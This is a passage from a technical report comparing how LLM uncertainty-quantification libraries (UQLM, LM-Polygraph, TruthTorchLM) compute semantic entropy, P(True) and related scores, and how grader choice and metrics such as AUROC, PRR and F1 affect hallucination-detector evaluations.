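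CVS Health's documentation is inconsistent about the divisor. The tutorial's text gives it as log m without defining m, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan divide by log(m + 1), where m is the number of samples. The tutorial's printed score of 0.727 matches log(m + 1). An earlier version of CVS Health's definition also used log m, but the current page uses log(m + 1). Log m would be correct if m included the original response, as it does in CVS Health's *Semantic Sets Confidence*, which covers a scorer based on the number of clusters.

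A developer who reimplemented the tutorial's formula and took m to be 10 would get 0.715 for this question. The tutorial's tuned threshold is 0.72, so the developer's version would reject an answer that UQLM accepts. It could also produce negative scores, such as −0.04 for eleven answers that all differ.

### Counts or token probabilities

UQLM uses the name `semantic_negentropy` for two formulas. In `BlackBoxUQ`, the probability of a cluster is its share of the answers. `WhiteBoxUQ` weights each cluster by the sum of its responses' probabilities, according to CVS Health's *Semantic Negentropy (Token-Probability-Based)*. Both classes return the score in a column called `semantic_negentropy`, so users can't tell from a saved table of results which formula was used unless they also record the class.

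The tutorial uses a third class, `SemanticEntropy`, which returns both versions under separate names:

| Version | Entropy | Confidence | Tuned threshold | Decision on answer E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.655 | 0.727 | 0.72 | Accept |
| Token probabilities | 0.669 | 0.721 | 0.73 | Reject |

The two scores differ by only 0.006, but the wrong answer passes one test and fails the other. One question isn't enough to tell which version detects errors better. On the half of the questions that CVS Health kept for evaluation, the two versions had almost the same F1-score (0.870 for counts and 0.863 for token probabilities).

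Bouchard and Chauhan's paper calls the token-probability version unbounded and therefore hard to normalise. That is true of formulas that average the logarithms of very small probabilities. But if the library rescales the cluster weights so that they add up to 1, the entropy of 11 answers can't exceed ln 11. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which follows Farquhar and colleagues' method, includes this step:

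P(Cᵢ) = s(Cᵢ) / Σ s(C)

Here s(C) is the summed probability of the answers in cluster C. UQLM probably rescales too, because four questions with unanimous answers in the tutorial all have a token-probability entropy of 0.000000. Without rescaling, the entropy would be that low only if the model were almost perfectly certain every time.

If UQLM does rescale, the entropy of 0.669 implies weights of about 0.61 for E and 0.39 for A. Dividing these weights among the seven E answers and four A answers gives each E about 0.89 times the probability of each A. A one-token answer to a fixed prompt has the same probability on every run, so the model gave A, the correct answer, a slightly higher probability than E, and E was sampled more often by chance. The summed weights still reflect much of that chance imbalance because they include E's probability seven times and A's four times. Counting each distinct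 answer once would give A a weight of 0.53 and E a weight of 0.47.

### Repeated answers in LM-Polygraph

In the original definition by Kuhn and colleagues, the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Each string is counted once, however many times the model produces it.

LM-Polygraph handles repeats differently by default, as LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy* shows. The code adds the probabilities of all the samples in a cluster, including repeats, and takes the logarithm of each sum. It then averages these logarithms over the samples and reverses the sign. Suppose that the model gives E a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.4, and consider only the ten samples. The sum for E is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 and the sum for A is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the score is

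−(6 ln 3.6 + 4 ln 1.6) / 10 = −0.957

An ordinary entropy can't be negative. This one is negative because the sums are greater than 1 and so aren't probabilities. With the option `use_unique_responses=True`, the code adds each distinct string once and gets the expected value:

−(6 ln 0.6 + 4 ln 0.4) / 10 = 0.673

The default still ranks some questions correctly. If every meaning has only one wording and the samples match the model's probabilities, the default score equals 2H − ln N, where H is the true entropy and N is the number of samples. The score then always rises with entropy.

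The ranking can go wrong when the wording varies. Suppose a model answers another question in ten wordings that mean the same thing, each with a probability of 0.05. The probabilities sum to 0.5, so the score is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. LM-Polygraph's default therefore rates this question as far more uncertain than the one with the E and A answers, which scores −0.957. Counting gives the opposite order, with an entropy of 0 for this question and 0.673 for the other. Rescaling the weights solves the problem, because a single cluster then always has a probability of 1. Counting unique responses doesn't help here, because no wording repeats.

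LM-Polygraph at least labels its variants in its results. The default is "SemanticEntropy", the version without repeats is "SemanticEntropyUnique", and the version based on counts is "SemanticEntropyEmpirical".

### The uncertain case of TruthTorchLM

TruthTorchLM's documentation does not establish which formula the library uses for semantic entropy. Yaldiz and colleagues credit the method to Kuhn and colleagues, but neither their paper nor their package page gives an equation.

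The closest evidence is the 2025 comparison of 19 methods by several of the same researchers. There, Bakman and colleagues define semantic entropy as

SE = −(1/|C|) Σ ln P(cᵢ)

where |C| is the number of clusters and the sum has one term per cluster. The same equation appears in the MARS paper by Bakman and colleagues, and it goes back to Kuhn and colleagues, who describe it as an unbiased estimate of the entropy. It is unbiased if every sample contributes a term, so that a cluster with nine answers counts nine times. If each cluster contributes only one term, as the notation suggests, a rare answer has as much influence as a common one.

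The next table applies several formulas to ten sampled one-letter answers. It assumes that each letter's probability equals its share of the samples, and it leaves out the original response.

| Formula | 9 and 1 | 6 and 4 | Ten different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the shares | 0.325 | 0.673 | 2.303 |
| Summed probabilities with repeats, rescaled | 0.066 | 0.617 | 2.303 |
| LM-Polygraph, default | −1.652 | −0.957 | 2.303 |
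| LM-Polygraph, unique responses | 0.325 | 0.673 | 2.303 |
| LM-Polygraph, counts with the "direct" option | 1.084 | 3.305 | 2.303 |
| Average with one term per cluster | 1.204 | 0.714 | 2.303 |

Uncertainty should rise from left to right, and it does in the first four rows, although the numbers differ. The average with one term per cluster treats a nine-to-one split as more uncertain than a six-to-four split. With two clusters whose probabilities add up to 1, this formula is lowest for an even split, where uncertainty should be highest, and rises as the split becomes more lopsided.

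LM-Polygraph's "direct" option fails in another way. It calculates the usual entropy term for each cluster but adds it once per sample instead of once per cluster. As a result, ten samples split six to four between two clusters score higher than ten different answers.

Readers can't tell which formula TruthTorchLM uses from semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.799 on TriviaQA in the library's evaluation. If the library rescales the weights, even the average with one term per cluster gives unanimous answers a score of 0, and separating unanimous from divided answers may be enough for a respectable AUROC. Users can check the formula by reading the `SemanticEntropy` class in their installed version. They can also run it on one question whose answers split unevenly and one whose answers split evenly, then compare the scores.

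### Changes that keep the ranking

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a library applies the same increasing function to every score. It also stays the same if the function is decreasing, as when UQLM turns entropy into confidence, as long as the evaluation reverses the direction of the scores.

| Change | Can it alter the ranking of questions? |
|---|---|
| Using base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones | No |
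| Dividing every entropy by ln 10 instead of ln 11 | No |
| Subtracting the normalised entropy from 1 | No, after reversing the direction |
| Reporting an average log-probability instead of a geometric mean | No |
| Adding the original response to the samples | Yes |
| Weighting clusters by token probability instead of counts | Yes |
| Adding repeated strings only once | Yes |
| Rescaling the cluster weights to add up to 1 | Yes |
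| Averaging over clusters instead of samples | Yes |
| Normalising by length | Yes |

A divisor is harmless only if it is the same for every question. If some API calls fail and a library adjusts the divisor for the number of answers it received, questions with the same entropy can get different scores.

Changing a formula in a way that preserves the ranking of scores doesn't affect AUROC, but it can affect thresholds and ensembles. The entropy of the six-to-four split is 0.971 in base 2 and 0.673 with the natural logarithm, so a limit of 0.8 would flag the answer in base 2 and pass it with the natural logarithm. An ensemble with fixed weights also uses the actual values, so halving one component's scores halves its influence.

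When two published tables report different AUROCs for the same model, questions and samples, the gap can come from how the papers weight the clusters, but not from a different logarithm or divisor.

### Length normalisation

Replacing the probability of a whole answer with the geometric mean of its token probabilities can reverse the order of two answers:

| Answer | Tokens | Probability of each token | Whole answer | Length-normalised |
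|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Long | 10 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The whole-answer probability is higher for the short answer, although the model was less sure of each of its tokens. Length normalisation gives the long answer the higher score, but it can also hide a low-probability token among many high-probability ones. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a study of automated graders, treats the two forms as separate methods, which is sensible because they can rank answers differently.

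Length normalisation also changes semantic entropy when the library weights clusters by probability. Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question once with "KRAS G12C.", which has three tokens, and once with a 12-token sentence naming G12D. In each answer, the first token has a probability of 0.5 and every other token 0.9.

| | "KRAS G12C." | Sentence naming G12D | Semantic entropy after rescaling |
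|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probability | 0.41 | 0.16 | |
| Weight | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.592 |
| Length-normalised score | 0.74 | 0.86 | |
| Weight | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.690 |

Without length normalisation, G12C is clearly the more probable meaning. With it, G12D scores slightly higher because its sentence contains more tokens that are easy to predict. The length-normalised scores add up to 1.60, so they can't be probabilities of two different answers. Bakman and colleagues acknowledge in the MARS paper that these scores don't form a probability distribution. A library that puts them into an entropy formula without rescaling can get negative values, as LM-Polygraph does with repeated answers.

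Farquhar and colleagues normalise by length before adding up the probabilities in each cluster. UQLM does the same by default through its `length_normalize` setting, but LM-Polygraph's semantic entropy code doesn't normalise by length. The setting makes no difference for the one-letter answers in CVS Health's tutorial, as long as each answer is a single token, but it could account for much of the gap between two libraries' scores when answers are full sentences.

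Older versions of UQLM may not offer the choice, since an earlier CVS Health reference page for the `SemanticEntropy` class lists no `length_normalize` setting. Users of such a version would have to check how it calculates a response's probability before comparing its scores with those from the current version.

### P(True) with and without sampled answers

P(True) also has more than one version, because some prompts include sampled answers and shorter ones contain only the question and the original response.

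| Source | Sampled answers in the prompt | How the model replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthTorchLM paper | None, according to its list of methods | Not documented |
| Bakman and colleagues' 2025 comparison | Yes | A full sentence ending in "true" or "false" |
| UQLM | None, since it makes only one extra call | Not documented |
| LM-Polygraph's `PTrueSampling` | Yes | Chooses between "1. True" and "2. False" |

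When the prompt includes sampled answers, P(True) can depend on whether the original answer agrees with them as well as on the model's own knowledge, which makes it partly a consistency method. Suppose the original response to the sotorasib question is "KRAS G12D." and four of the five samples name G12C. The longer prompt shows that the original answer is in the minority, which should make the model less likely to reply "true".

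The same information could do harm when a model repeats a misconception. All five samples would then support the false answer, which could make the model more likely to approve it. The shorter prompt doesn't add this false support, but the model may still approve the answer.

The longer version adds little cost if the user is already running semantic entropy, because the same samples could serve both methods.

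Results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the other. In Bakman and colleagues' comparison using Llama-3-8B, P(True) thresholds set on TriviaQA missed the target share of detected errors by an average of 3.5 percentage points on other TriviaQA questions. When the thresholds were set on GSM8K instead, they missed it by 25.5 points. Those figures come from the version with sampled answers, so a UQLM user can't assume that thresholds for the shorter version would transfer equally badly.

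The reply format also affects the score. LM-Polygraph's `lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true_sampling` module defines the score as the negative log-probability of the token "True". But the prompt numbers its options, so a model might reply "1" instead. If "True" has a probability of 0.5 and "1" has 0.4, the score uses only the 0.5, although the first option has a total probability of 0.9. The full-sentence format avoids the numbers, but the software then has to find the right token after several others.

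Taking the negative logarithm of the probabilities doesn't affect how answers rank. A probability of 0.5 becomes an uncertainty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.11, so the less probable answer is still the more uncertain one. Changing the prompt can affect the ranking because it changes the probabilities.

### Other scores called entropy

TruthTorchLM has a method called simply "Entropy", which does not group answers by meaning. Its package page by Yaldiz and colleagues credits it to *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, a paper by Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales. Bakman and colleagues give the formula as

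H = −(1/B) Σ ln P̃(s_b)

where B is the number of samples and P̃(s_b) is the length-normalised probability of sample b. With six E answers at 0.6 and four A answers at 0.4, the result is 0.673. This equals the semantic entropy only because each meaning has a single wording.

This entropy also depends on how the answers are generated. The MARS paper describes Malinin and Gales's original method as using beam search, which looks for a set of highly probable answers instead of drawing them at random. In the E and A example, beam search would return each letter once, so A would count as much as E and the average would be 0.714.

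LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.monte_carlo_normalized_sequence_entropy* calls its version length-normalised predictive entropy. The name is clumsy, but it makes the method harder to confuse with semantic entropy.

UQLM has a related scorer with a different formula. In the notes for version 0.4.0, CVS Health introduced it as "Monte carlo predictive entropy", but the notes for 0.5.4 describe `monte_carlo_probability` as the average sequence probability across the samples. Averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging their logarithms:

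| Question | Probabilities of five samples | Average probability | Average negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Four at 0.7, one at 0.01 | 0.56 | 1.21 |

The model looks more confident on question 2 under the average probability, but more confident on question 1 under the entropy formula, because the logarithm heavily penalises the one improbable answer. A user who expects UQLM's scorer to reproduce a published predictive entropy may therefore get a different ranking as well as different scores.

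The toolkits also compute entropy over the candidates for a single token, as in UQLM's top-K negentropy, or over answers to rephrased questions, as in TruthTorchLM's self-detection. These scores share a mathematical form but apply it to different things, so their values aren't directly comparable.

### UQLM's renamed scorer

A method's formula can also change between versions of the same library. Until the end of 2025, UQLM's name for the geometric mean of the token probabilities was `normalized_probability`. Version 0.4.0, released on 12 November 2025, added a separate scorer called `sequence_probability`. CVS Health announced at the time that `sequence_probability` would replace `normalized_probability` and return the same length-normalised value.

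The replacement came in version 0.5.0 on 8 January 2026. `WhiteBoxUQ` and `UQEnsemble` no longer accept `normalized_probability`, and `sequence_probability` now normalises by length unless the user sets `length_normalize=False`. The announcement implies that `sequence_probability` had previously returned the plain product. For "KRAS G12C.", with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the effect would be:

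| Requested scorer | Version 0.4 | Version 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| `normalized_probability` | 0.71 | No longer accepted |
| `sequence_probability` with default settings | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| `sequence_probability` with `length_normalize=False` | – | 0.36 |

Scripts that request the old name and code that looks for the old column in the results need updating. The second row is more dangerous because the script keeps running. With a threshold of 0.6, the same answer would fail before the upgrade and pass after it. The ranking of answers with different lengths could also change.

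The current default suits most users, but anyone comparing `sequence_probability` results from before and after the change should recompute one set with the matching setting. Token-probability semantic entropy scores from before version 0.4.0 call for the same caution, because that release fixed a bug in how the `SemanticEntropy` class handled log-probabilities. CVS Health doesn't explain in its notes how the bug affected the scores.

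## How answers are graded and detectors are scored

A detector's AUROC and PRR depend on the grader as well as on the confidence scores. Take five answers with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and suppose a grader marks the third and fifth wrong. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except one, where 0.4 is right and 0.6 is wrong, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Other graders could give quite different results for the same five scores:

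| Grader | Accuracy | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the third and fifth answers wrong | 60% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Accepts the third answer too | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rejects the first answer too | 40% | 0.50 | −0.17 |

PRR measures how accuracy changes as answers are discarded one at a time, starting with the lowest confidence. In the top row, the accuracy of the remaining answers is 60%, 75%, 67%, 100% and 100%. Random discarding would stay at 60% on average, and perfect discarding would give 60%, 75% and then 100% three times. Summed over the five steps, the top row gains 102 percentage points over random discarding and perfect discarding gains 135, so PRR is the ratio of the two, 0.75. Libraries may compute the area under the curve slightly differently. PRR falls further than AUROC in the last row because the most confident answer is included at every step, so an error there lowers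 all five accuracies.

### Which graders the libraries offer

| Library | Grader | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| TruthTorchLM | Exact match | The answer and the reference are the same string |
| TruthTorchLM | ROUGE | The two texts share enough words |
| TruthTorchLM | BLEU | The two texts share enough short runs of words |
| TruthTorchLM | `ModelJudge` | A language model reads the question, the answer and the reference |
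| UQLM | The user's own function | Any rule the user writes in Python |
| UQLM | `LLMGrader` | A language model reads the question, the answer and the reference |

These language-model graders see the reference answer, unlike the judges that UQLM uses as detectors. Hoche and colleagues ask their grader only whether an answer matches the reference. This is much easier than judging correctness without a reference, and a model can often do it without knowing the fact in question.

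Yaldiz and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as the `ModelJudge` in their code examples, but they describe the grader in their published evaluation only as a language model. If that grader was also GPT-4o-mini, it graded its own answers in half of the results.

UQLM needs a grader to tune an ensemble. The default used to be a hallucination classifier from Vectara, but that model became gated, so users can't download it freely. CVS Health replaced it with `LLMGrader` in version 0.4.0. The ensemble tutorial still names the Vectara model as the default, so readers could report the wrong grader. Ensemble weights tuned before and after the change may also differ, even with the same questions and scorers.

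According to CVS Health's *uqlm.utils.grader.LLMGrader*, the LLMGrader class returns true or false for each response, and the user sets the temperature on the model object. A temperature of 0 is the sensible choice for grading, since a grader that samples its verdicts may give a different verdict on a second run. An older CVS Health reference page lists a `tune_from_graded` method, which accepts existing labels, such as those from human reviewers.

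### A model that grades itself

Bouchard and colleagues explain that UQLM's tuning has the model grade its own answers by default. Giving the grader a reference answer reduces grading errors, but some can remain. For example, if a model treats KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as two names for one protein, it might answer "KRAS G12D" and then, as grader, accept that as a match for the reference "KRAS G12C".

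The ensemble may also include the same model as a judge, which would probably approve the answer for the same reason. The judge's high score then matches the grade of "correct", so the optimiser gives the judge more weight. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, warn about using one model as both the grader and part of the detector. They expect the effect to be modest because such grading errors are fairly rare. The user can easily avoid the problem by passing a function that calls another model or, for numbers and multiple-choice letters, compares the final answers in a few lines of code.

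If the same grader labels a trained detector's training and test answers, the detector can learn the grader's biases and score higher on the test for matching them. Hoche and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to label their training answers and Llama-3.1-70B to label their test answers. Anyone who trains LARS or SAPLMA on their own questions could also use different graders for the two sets.

### Why word overlap is a poor grader

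ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Dividing its length by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing by the length of the reference gives recall. The usual score, F1, combines the two, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. With "KRAS G12C" as the reference, three answers to the sotorasib question get these scores:

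| Answer | Correct? | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sotorasib is a drug that targets the KRAS G12C protein | Yes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| KRAS G12D | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No threshold grades all three answers correctly, because the wrong protein scores higher than the correct sentence. A threshold of 0.3, which several studies use, accepts all of them. Exact match rejects G12D, but it also rejects the correct sentence. Standard BLEU counts runs of up to four words, so it works poorly with a two-word reference. Recall alone ignores the length of the answer and would grade all three correctly at a threshold of 1, but it would also accept "KRAS G12C or KRAS G12D".

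Grading errors do less harm if they are random. When half of the answers are right and a grader flips each label with probability p, the measured AUROC follows a formula from Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of the grades are wrong at random (p = 0.1), a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.78 and one with 0.75 scores 0.70, so the first still ranks higher. The loss is larger when wrong answers are rare. If 90% of the answers are right, the same error rate means that half of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the first detector's measured AUROC falls to 0.67.

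ROUGE's errors depend on answer length. A long correct answer tends to get both a low ROUGE F1 and a low sequence probability, so the grader marks it wrong, a detector based on that probability gives it low confidence, and the benchmark counts this as a successful detection. Santilli and colleagues prove that any such bias shared by grader and detector distorts AUROC and can change the ranking of detectors. If a detector instead gives higher confidence to the answers that the grader wrongly rejects, its AUROC comes out too low.

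Their experiments covered seven graders, eight detectors, four models and four question datasets. They tested answer length by itself as a detector. Length was competitive when the grader used word overlap or embeddings, but came last when the grader was a language model. They suggest that the same length bias inflated the rank of sequence probability in the original LM-Polygraph paper, which graded answers with ROUGE and BERTScore.

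### How far the results move

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 with GPT-4o-mini as a grader. The researchers generated ten samples per question at a temperature of 1 and graded a separate answer drawn at 0.1. These are the AUROC values for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open:

| Detector | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the hidden states | 0.925 | 0.678 |
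| EigenScore, the score used in INSIDE | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. Perplexity, which ranks answers exactly as length-normalised probability does, drops from a respectable score to one not far above chance. The researchers report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, the one obtained with ROUGE, gives 31%.

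Switching from ROUGE to a language-model grader lowered detector scores most with Mistral on NQ-Open. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored higher under the language-model grader (0.832) than under ROUGE (0.769). Adding five example answers to the prompt nearly closed the gap between graders for several detectors with Llama, probably because its answers then looked more like the references. With Mistral, perplexity's average score still fell from 0.806 under ROUGE to 0.645 under the language-model grader.

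The researchers then repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding new facts. With four repetitions, the ROUGE-based AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964, which means the benchmark largely measures answer length.

The two studies differ on whether answer length really predicts errors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, average answer length reached 0.713 with Mistral even under the language-model grader, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. Santilli and colleagues found that length did worst under such a grader. The difference may arise because they asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. Answer length takes one line of code to compute, so any comparison of detectors should include it as a baseline.

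A researcher could also choose the grader that flatters a favourite method. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this deliberately. They counted how often each detector finished in the top three across their question-answering tests, first with an average of several language-model graders and then with whichever grader suited the detector best:

| Detector | Top three, averaged graders | Top three, most favourable grader |
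|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 12.5% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

A team that tries two graders and keeps the one with "more sensible" results can bias its detector scores, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

### How well language models grade

Language models are the best automatic graders in these studies, but they are far from perfect. In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people labelled each of 200 Mistral answers. GPT-4o-mini's agreement score with them was 0.723, and ROUGE's was 0.142. Both should score higher on an ordinary set of answers, because the researchers chose this set to include many on which the two graders disagreed. Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 Qwen2.5-7B answers, and language-model graders again agreed with people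 most often.

Human graders also disagree. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) between two annotators of 0.88 on TriviaQA answers and 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous questions, where even a perfect grader would have no single correct answer to grade against.

The same study examined 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 91% used automatic graders. Only 23% of those checked the grader against human judgments. The researchers also labelled answers from four models by hand, 100 for each combination of model and question set, and calculated the AUROC of seven detectors with human and automatic labels. On TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, language models were good graders, while exact match and BLEU were among the worst. ROUGE-L was good at a threshold of 0.1 but mediocre at 0.3.

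Grading errors lower the best detectors' scores most. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 on those answers with human labels, and lost 0.11 on average even with good graders. The weakest detector started at 0.69 and lost 0.07. Some of this difference is expected, because random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, which lowers the highest score most, and the detector that scores highest on 100 questions was probably a bit lucky. But random errors can't raise an AUROC above its true value, so they don't explain the results on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, where bad graders raised the weakest detector, predictive entropy, from 0.67 to an average of 0.96.

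Graders with similar F1-scores, even around 0.8 to 0.9, produced noticeably different rankings of the detectors, because the rankings depend on whether a grader's errors fall on confident or unconfident answers. The researchers therefore recommend checking a grader as part of the evaluation by labeling some answers by hand, computing each detector's AUROC with the hand labels and with the grader's labels, and seeing whether the conclusions hold. They found that a fairly small number of hand labels was enough to tell good graders from bad ones.

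Switching between language model graders seems to matter less than switching from ROUGE to a language model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) replaced a Llama grader with Qwen2.5-72B in nine combinations of task and model. The detector rankings from the two graders correlated at 0.906 to 0.995, but the graders agreed on only 72% of long answers from Mistral 7B. Similar rankings don't show that either grader is right, since two language models may share a bias and the researchers didn't check Qwen's grades against human grades.

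When a table reports a model's accuracy alongside a detector's AUROC, the choice of grader can affect the accuracy much more than the AUROC. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) graded answers to 790 questions by word overlap and again with Llama-3.2-3B. The share marked correct rose from 25.9% to 54.6%, while the detector's AUROC rose only from 0.571 to 0.599, well within the margin of error.

Averaging results from several graders makes AUROC scores less noisy. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with one language-model grader, the standard deviation of an AUROC can reach 0.04, as large as many of the gaps between methods in published tables. Using four graders roughly halves this deviation, and using more than about ten helps little further. They compute a separate AUROC for each grader and average the results, rather than pooling the verdicts first. With this procedure, they found that weighting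 tokens by meaning, as SAR does, did more harm than good in most settings. Yaldiz and colleagues, who mention only one grader, ranked SAR first among the untrained methods with LLaMA-3-8B. The studies also differ in other ways, but their conflicting results are a reason not to choose SAR based on one table.

A program can grade some tasks without any judgement, by comparing numbers, running unit tests on generated code or checking that a text meets a formal constraint. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend including such tasks, and UQLM's short-answer experiments mostly use them. But a detector that works on maths may not work on open questions, which a program can't grade.

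### What each metric hides

| Metric | TruthTorchLM | UQLM | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Yes | Yes | How many errors get past a given threshold |
| PRR | Yes | Not listed | The model's accuracy |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | Yes | Yes | Whether a high value comes from the detector or from a high share of right answers |
| Filtered accuracy | As an area under the curve | As a plot | How many answers the user has to discard, unless the plot includes it |
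| F1 | Yes | Yes | How many wrong answers the detector catches |

AUROC weights every pair of answers equally, while PRR gives most weight to the answers with the highest confidence. In Yaldiz and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, self-detection has a higher AUROC than Google search check (0.799 to 0.779) but a much lower PRR (0.587 to 0.673). Google search check is therefore probably better for someone who publishes only the safest answers and needs nearly all of them to be correct. PRR can also drop below 0 when discarding unconfident answers makes the rest slightly worse, as it did for the attention score on LLaMA's maths answers (−0.024).

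F1 is the easiest to misread. In CVS Health's tutorial on tuning an ensemble, GPT-4o-mini answers 100 maths problems and gets 89 right. The tuned ensemble has a precision of 0.935, a recall of 0.978 and an F1 of 0.956, which looks excellent. These figures imply the following counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 87 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 5 |

The ensemble missed six of the eleven errors. As in Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments, accepting every answer would have scored almost as well, with an F1 of 0.942. Filtered accuracy is more informative. It rises from 89% to 93.5% after the user discards seven answers.

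This problem affects how UQLM is tuned as well as how results are presented. By default, UQLM picks the weights that maximise AUROC and then the threshold that maximises F1. With an accurate model, F1 favours a lenient threshold because most answers are right and a strict threshold would reject many of them. CVS Health also lists balanced accuracy as an objective, which averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. On the counts above, it would be 0.72, compared with 0.50 for accepting everything. Balanced accuracy is a better default for users who mainly want to catch errors.

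### Turning scores into probabilities

The libraries offer three main ways to calibrate scores:

| Method | Library | Needs labels | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | TruthTorchLM | No | Stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1 |
| Isotonic regression | Both | Yes | Fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises |
| Platt scaling | UQLM | Yes | Fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters |

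Min-max puts scores on the same scale, which helps when averaging them, but the results aren't probabilities. In the five-answer example, it turns 0.6 into 0.57 whether that answer is right or wrong. It is also sensitive to outliers. If one answer in a thousand has a log-probability of −50 and the rest lie between −5 and 0, nearly all the answers end up above 0.9.

Platt scaling passes the score s through the function

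probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

and chooses a and b to fit the labels. As long as a is positive, it keeps the order of the answers, so AUROC doesn't change. With only two parameters, it can make do with few labels, but it fits badly if the true relationship isn't S-shaped. Isotonic regression can follow any rising pattern and needs more data to do so reliably.

The five answers show how isotonic regression works and how it can mislead. From the lowest score to the highest, the labels are wrong, right, wrong, right, right. The wrong answer at 0.6 follows a right one at 0.4, which breaks the rule that the curve can't go down, so the method merges the two and gives both their average:

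| Raw score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Calibrated score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Calibration is perfect on these five answers because none of those at 0 are right, half of those at 0.5 are, and all of those at 1 are. AUROC also rises from 0.83 to 0.92, because the pair in the wrong order is now tied. Neither result shows how well the method works on new answers, since it was fitted to the labels of these five. The next answer with a raw score of 0.8 could still be wrong. With 1,000 answers the effect is much smaller, but it doesn't vanish.

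Users therefore need to fit the calibration on one set of questions and test it on another. Yaldiz and colleagues' code examples for calibration and evaluation both request 1,000 TriviaQA questions without specifying a split, so anyone who copies them should check that they don't load the same questions. CVS Health's ensemble tutorial uses 100 problems for tuning and another 100 for testing. Calibrating a tuned ensemble ideally requires a third set, since the ensemble's scores will look a little too good on the questions used to set its weights.

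UQLM has included a class for calibrating scores, `ScoreCalibrator`, since version 0.3.0. An accompanying function reports expected calibration error, the Brier score and other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. In the tutorial's test, a detector that scored every answer 0.89 would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the eleven errors.

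The grader's mistakes also affect calibration. If a grader rejects a tenth of the right answers because they are too wordy and accepts no wrong ones, a group of answers that is 90% right will get a calibrated score of 0.81. That score accurately estimates how often this grader would accept such an answer, but users may read it as the chance that the answer is right.

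## Long answers and generated code

A grader can mark a short answer such as "KRAS G12C" right or wrong, but a biography with thirty claims is usually partly right. If 24 of the claims are true, a confidence score of 0.8 for the whole text could be accurate, but it wouldn't show the reader which six are false. Semantic entropy is also little help, because it groups answers that entail each other, and two accurate biographies rarely do.

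Both libraries therefore split a long answer into claims and score each one. Even short texts contain many claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a paper from CVS Health, biographies written by five models averaged fewer than 100 words but contained 22 to 24 claims.

### How each library scores a claim

TruthTorchLM uses a language model to split the answer into single-sentence claims that make sense on their own, so "He was born in 1942" has to give the person's name instead of "He". A claim check method then scores each claim. Yaldiz and colleagues include three wrappers that let ordinary truth methods work on claims. One approach has a language model write questions that the claim would answer, then applies a method such as LARS to each question and its answer, which turns a long text into many short-answer problems. Other claim check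 methods need no truth method. For example, `AnswerClaimEntailment` collects fresh answers to such questions and uses an NLI model to check whether they entail the claim.

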